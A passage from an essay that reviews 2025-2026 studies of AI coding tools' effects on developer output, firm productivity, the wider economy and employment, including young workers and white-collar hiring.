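METR has since tried two ways around the problem. In a spring 2026 survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) asked how much more value they created with AI, as well as how much faster they worked. The answers can differ because a researcher may use AI to build an interactive chart that wouldn't have been worth a week of work before. But the survey still relies on people's own estimates. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), everyone got the same assignment, some with Claude Opus 4.6 and others with the newer Fable 5. People with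 Fable 5 got as far in about 4.4 hours as the others did in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast. The pilot can't show how either group would have done without AI, but it suggests that results from early 2025 are a poor guide to tools at the end of 2026.

### A company that doubled its code changes

In June 2025 the technology chief of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to double their output within a year using AI, measured in pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a program that a colleague reviews before it takes effect. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026.

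The company reached its target in the tenth month. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they first used AI, then kept growing with experience until it had doubled after about nine months. Working more days explained at most a fifth of the increase. The added pull requests were larger than before, so people had not just split the same work into smaller pieces. The share of changes that the company later reversed did not rise.

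He and colleagues compared each developer with their own earlier record because the early adopters had been more productive to begin with. But developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Under stricter controls for changes that affected everyone at the company, output rose by half instead of doubling. The setting was also unusually favorable, with no limits on AI spending. Output barely rose in old parts of the code.

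The faster pace added to reviewers' workload. Each handled about twice as many pull requests, more and more of them approved changes without comment, and automated tools soon reviewed more changes than people did. This partly supports Bender and Hanna's prediction that AI makes jobs worse. METR's volunteers are evidence against it, since many of them would rather lose paid work than go back to programming without AI.

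### From code to finished software

Customers still can't use a pull request. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted AI with a similar developer from a year earlier and measured output at every stage. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

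| Stage | Output after adopting AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as much |
| Commits (saved changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 times |

So commits rose 180%, but releases rose only 30%. The number of new apps rose in three of the four app marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps in the three months after release did not rise in any of them. The new apps may be worse, or people may need time to find them. The data also leave out software that companies write for themselves, where much of the benefit could be.

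The explanation is that people still have to do the later stages, such as deciding what to build, reviewing the code and testing the product. Demirer and colleagues estimate how easily more AI output can make up for a shortage of human effort. Their figure, an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, means that it mostly can't. If code C and human effort H count equally and both start at 1, that elasticity gives

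output = (½ × C⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3).

Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output by 21%. Ten times the code raises it by 26%, and adding even more code barely raises it further. The equal weights are only illustrative, but the calculation shows how a team can write far more code and deliver only a little more software.

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found the same pattern at the company level. They used records of 300 million work events at 718 firms, including code changes and calendar entries. After firms adopted coding agents, pull requests rose 23% and lines of code rose 30%. The number of finished pieces of work rose slightly, which could have been chance, and the data rule out an increase above 12%. Reviews took longer, and reviewers sent more changes back.

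These bottlenecks may not be permanent. A firm can hire more reviewers, and better models may need less checking. He and his colleagues point out that the computers companies bought between the 1970s and 1990s raised productivity only where firms also reorganized the work and trained people, which took years.

### From firms to the economy

The gain is smaller still for the whole economy than for one firm. Suppose programmers spend a third of their time writing code and AI halves that time, saving a sixth of their labor. If programmers' pay made up 2% of all costs in the economy, the saving would be about 0.3% of the total (0.02 × 1/6), though programmers would notice a large difference every day. Some of what one firm gains also comes from its rivals. If a new app draws its users from an older one, its developer earns more without raising the country's total income.

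National statistics can't easily detect an effect as small as Acemoglu's estimate, which comes to less than a tenth of a percentage point a year. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics initially estimated that output per hour grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2025, after falling in the first quarter. Recessions, layoffs and changes in consumer spending cause swings of several percentage points, so one strong or weak quarter doesn't prove whether AI is working.

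Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues predicted that AI would raise productivity at their firms by an average of 1.4% over the next three years, which is more than Acemoglu predicted for ten years. Their forecast deserves caution because most of them had seen no effect so far.

The claim that productivity gains would be small has partly held up. So far, gains have been small in firms' finished output and, as far as anyone can measure, in the economy as a whole. The claim no longer holds for writing code, where the gains are large.

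### Jobs

The most precise evidence on jobs comes from Denmark. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 occupations that AI could affect, including software development, accounting and teaching, and linked their answers to official payroll records. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), they reported that AI saved its users about 3% of their working time and had no detectable effect on their pay or hours. The first version of the study ruled out average effects larger than 1%. But the data end in 2024, before capable agents came into use.

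American businesses gave similar answers in the winter of 2025–26, when the Census Bureau asked how AI had affected their total employment over the previous six months. Tabarrok reports that 2.3% said it had increased, 2.0% that it had decreased and 95.7% that it had not changed. The answers had been almost the same two years earlier, when far fewer firms used AI. The firms Chen and Stratton studied didn't shrink measurably after adopting agents either, and the data rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in total staff.

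Studies of young workers are less reassuring. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen analyzed records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell 13% relative to less exposed occupations. Older workers in the same occupations kept their jobs. The researchers compared workers within the same firm, so a general slump at technology companies can't easily explain the difference. But the decline began soon after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, when few firms had changed how they worked. Interest rates also rose and a hiring boom ended at about the same time.

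Both kinds of finding can be true. If young people in exposed jobs make up 8% of a firm's staff and the firm employs 13% fewer of them, its total staff falls by only about 1%. Chen and Stratton could not have detected a fall that small. Their estimate for engineers alone is much less precise and doesn't exclude a fall of up to 13.8%.

In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, and RAISE US reported that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. Axios reported that white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The gap came from reduced hiring, not from layoffs. This fits the findings on young workers, who suffer first when firms stop hiring.

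The report calls AI a possible cause, and there is good reason not to claim more. The decline began in the spring of 2023, and that September only 3.7% of businesses used AI to produce goods or services, so AI is very unlikely to have started the decline, though it may have prolonged it. The 1.5 million figure also depends on the assumption that white-collar employment would have kept growing as it did before the pandemic, but firms that hired too many people in 2021 and 2022 would have slowed hiring even without AI.

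The claim that AI will not take people's jobs is partly upheld. It has held for most people who already had jobs, but looks doubtful for those trying to get their first. The claim that AI makes jobs worse is not scorable because the large studies measured employment, pay and output, not what the work is like.

### Slow effects and weak systems

Skeptics have often treated AI's small effect on the economy as evidence that it can't do much. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted in January 2025 that the first agents might join the workforce that year. A year later, Newport's *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* noted that this had not happened. Marcus told Newport that the technology behind agents would never deliver on such promises. Newport also had direct evidence of weakness, including an agent that spent fourteen minutes failing to choose an item from a menu on a website.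 The lack of a visible effect on companies was much weaker evidence of what agents could do, because firms take years to reorganize their work around any technology. Within months, agents were completing programming projects that would take a person months, while almost all businesses still reported no change in staff.

Enthusiasts make the opposite mistake when they infer job losses from AI's capabilities. Newport cites the educator Sal Khan, who predicted mass displacement of workers partly because someone had told him that AI agents could replace 80% of his call-center staff. Chen and Stratton quote a warning by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of "an oncoming white collar bloodbath". A system that can answer most calls may still leave the hard ones, and the firm has to decide who will handle them and what to do when the system is wrong.

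Some of the delay does come from what AI can't yet do. In November 2026 Epoch AI gave six models real assignments from its staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two models that lead its Capabilities Index. Assignments from one research organization are a narrow sample, but the test measures the quality of the work directly, unlike employment figures or benchmark scores.
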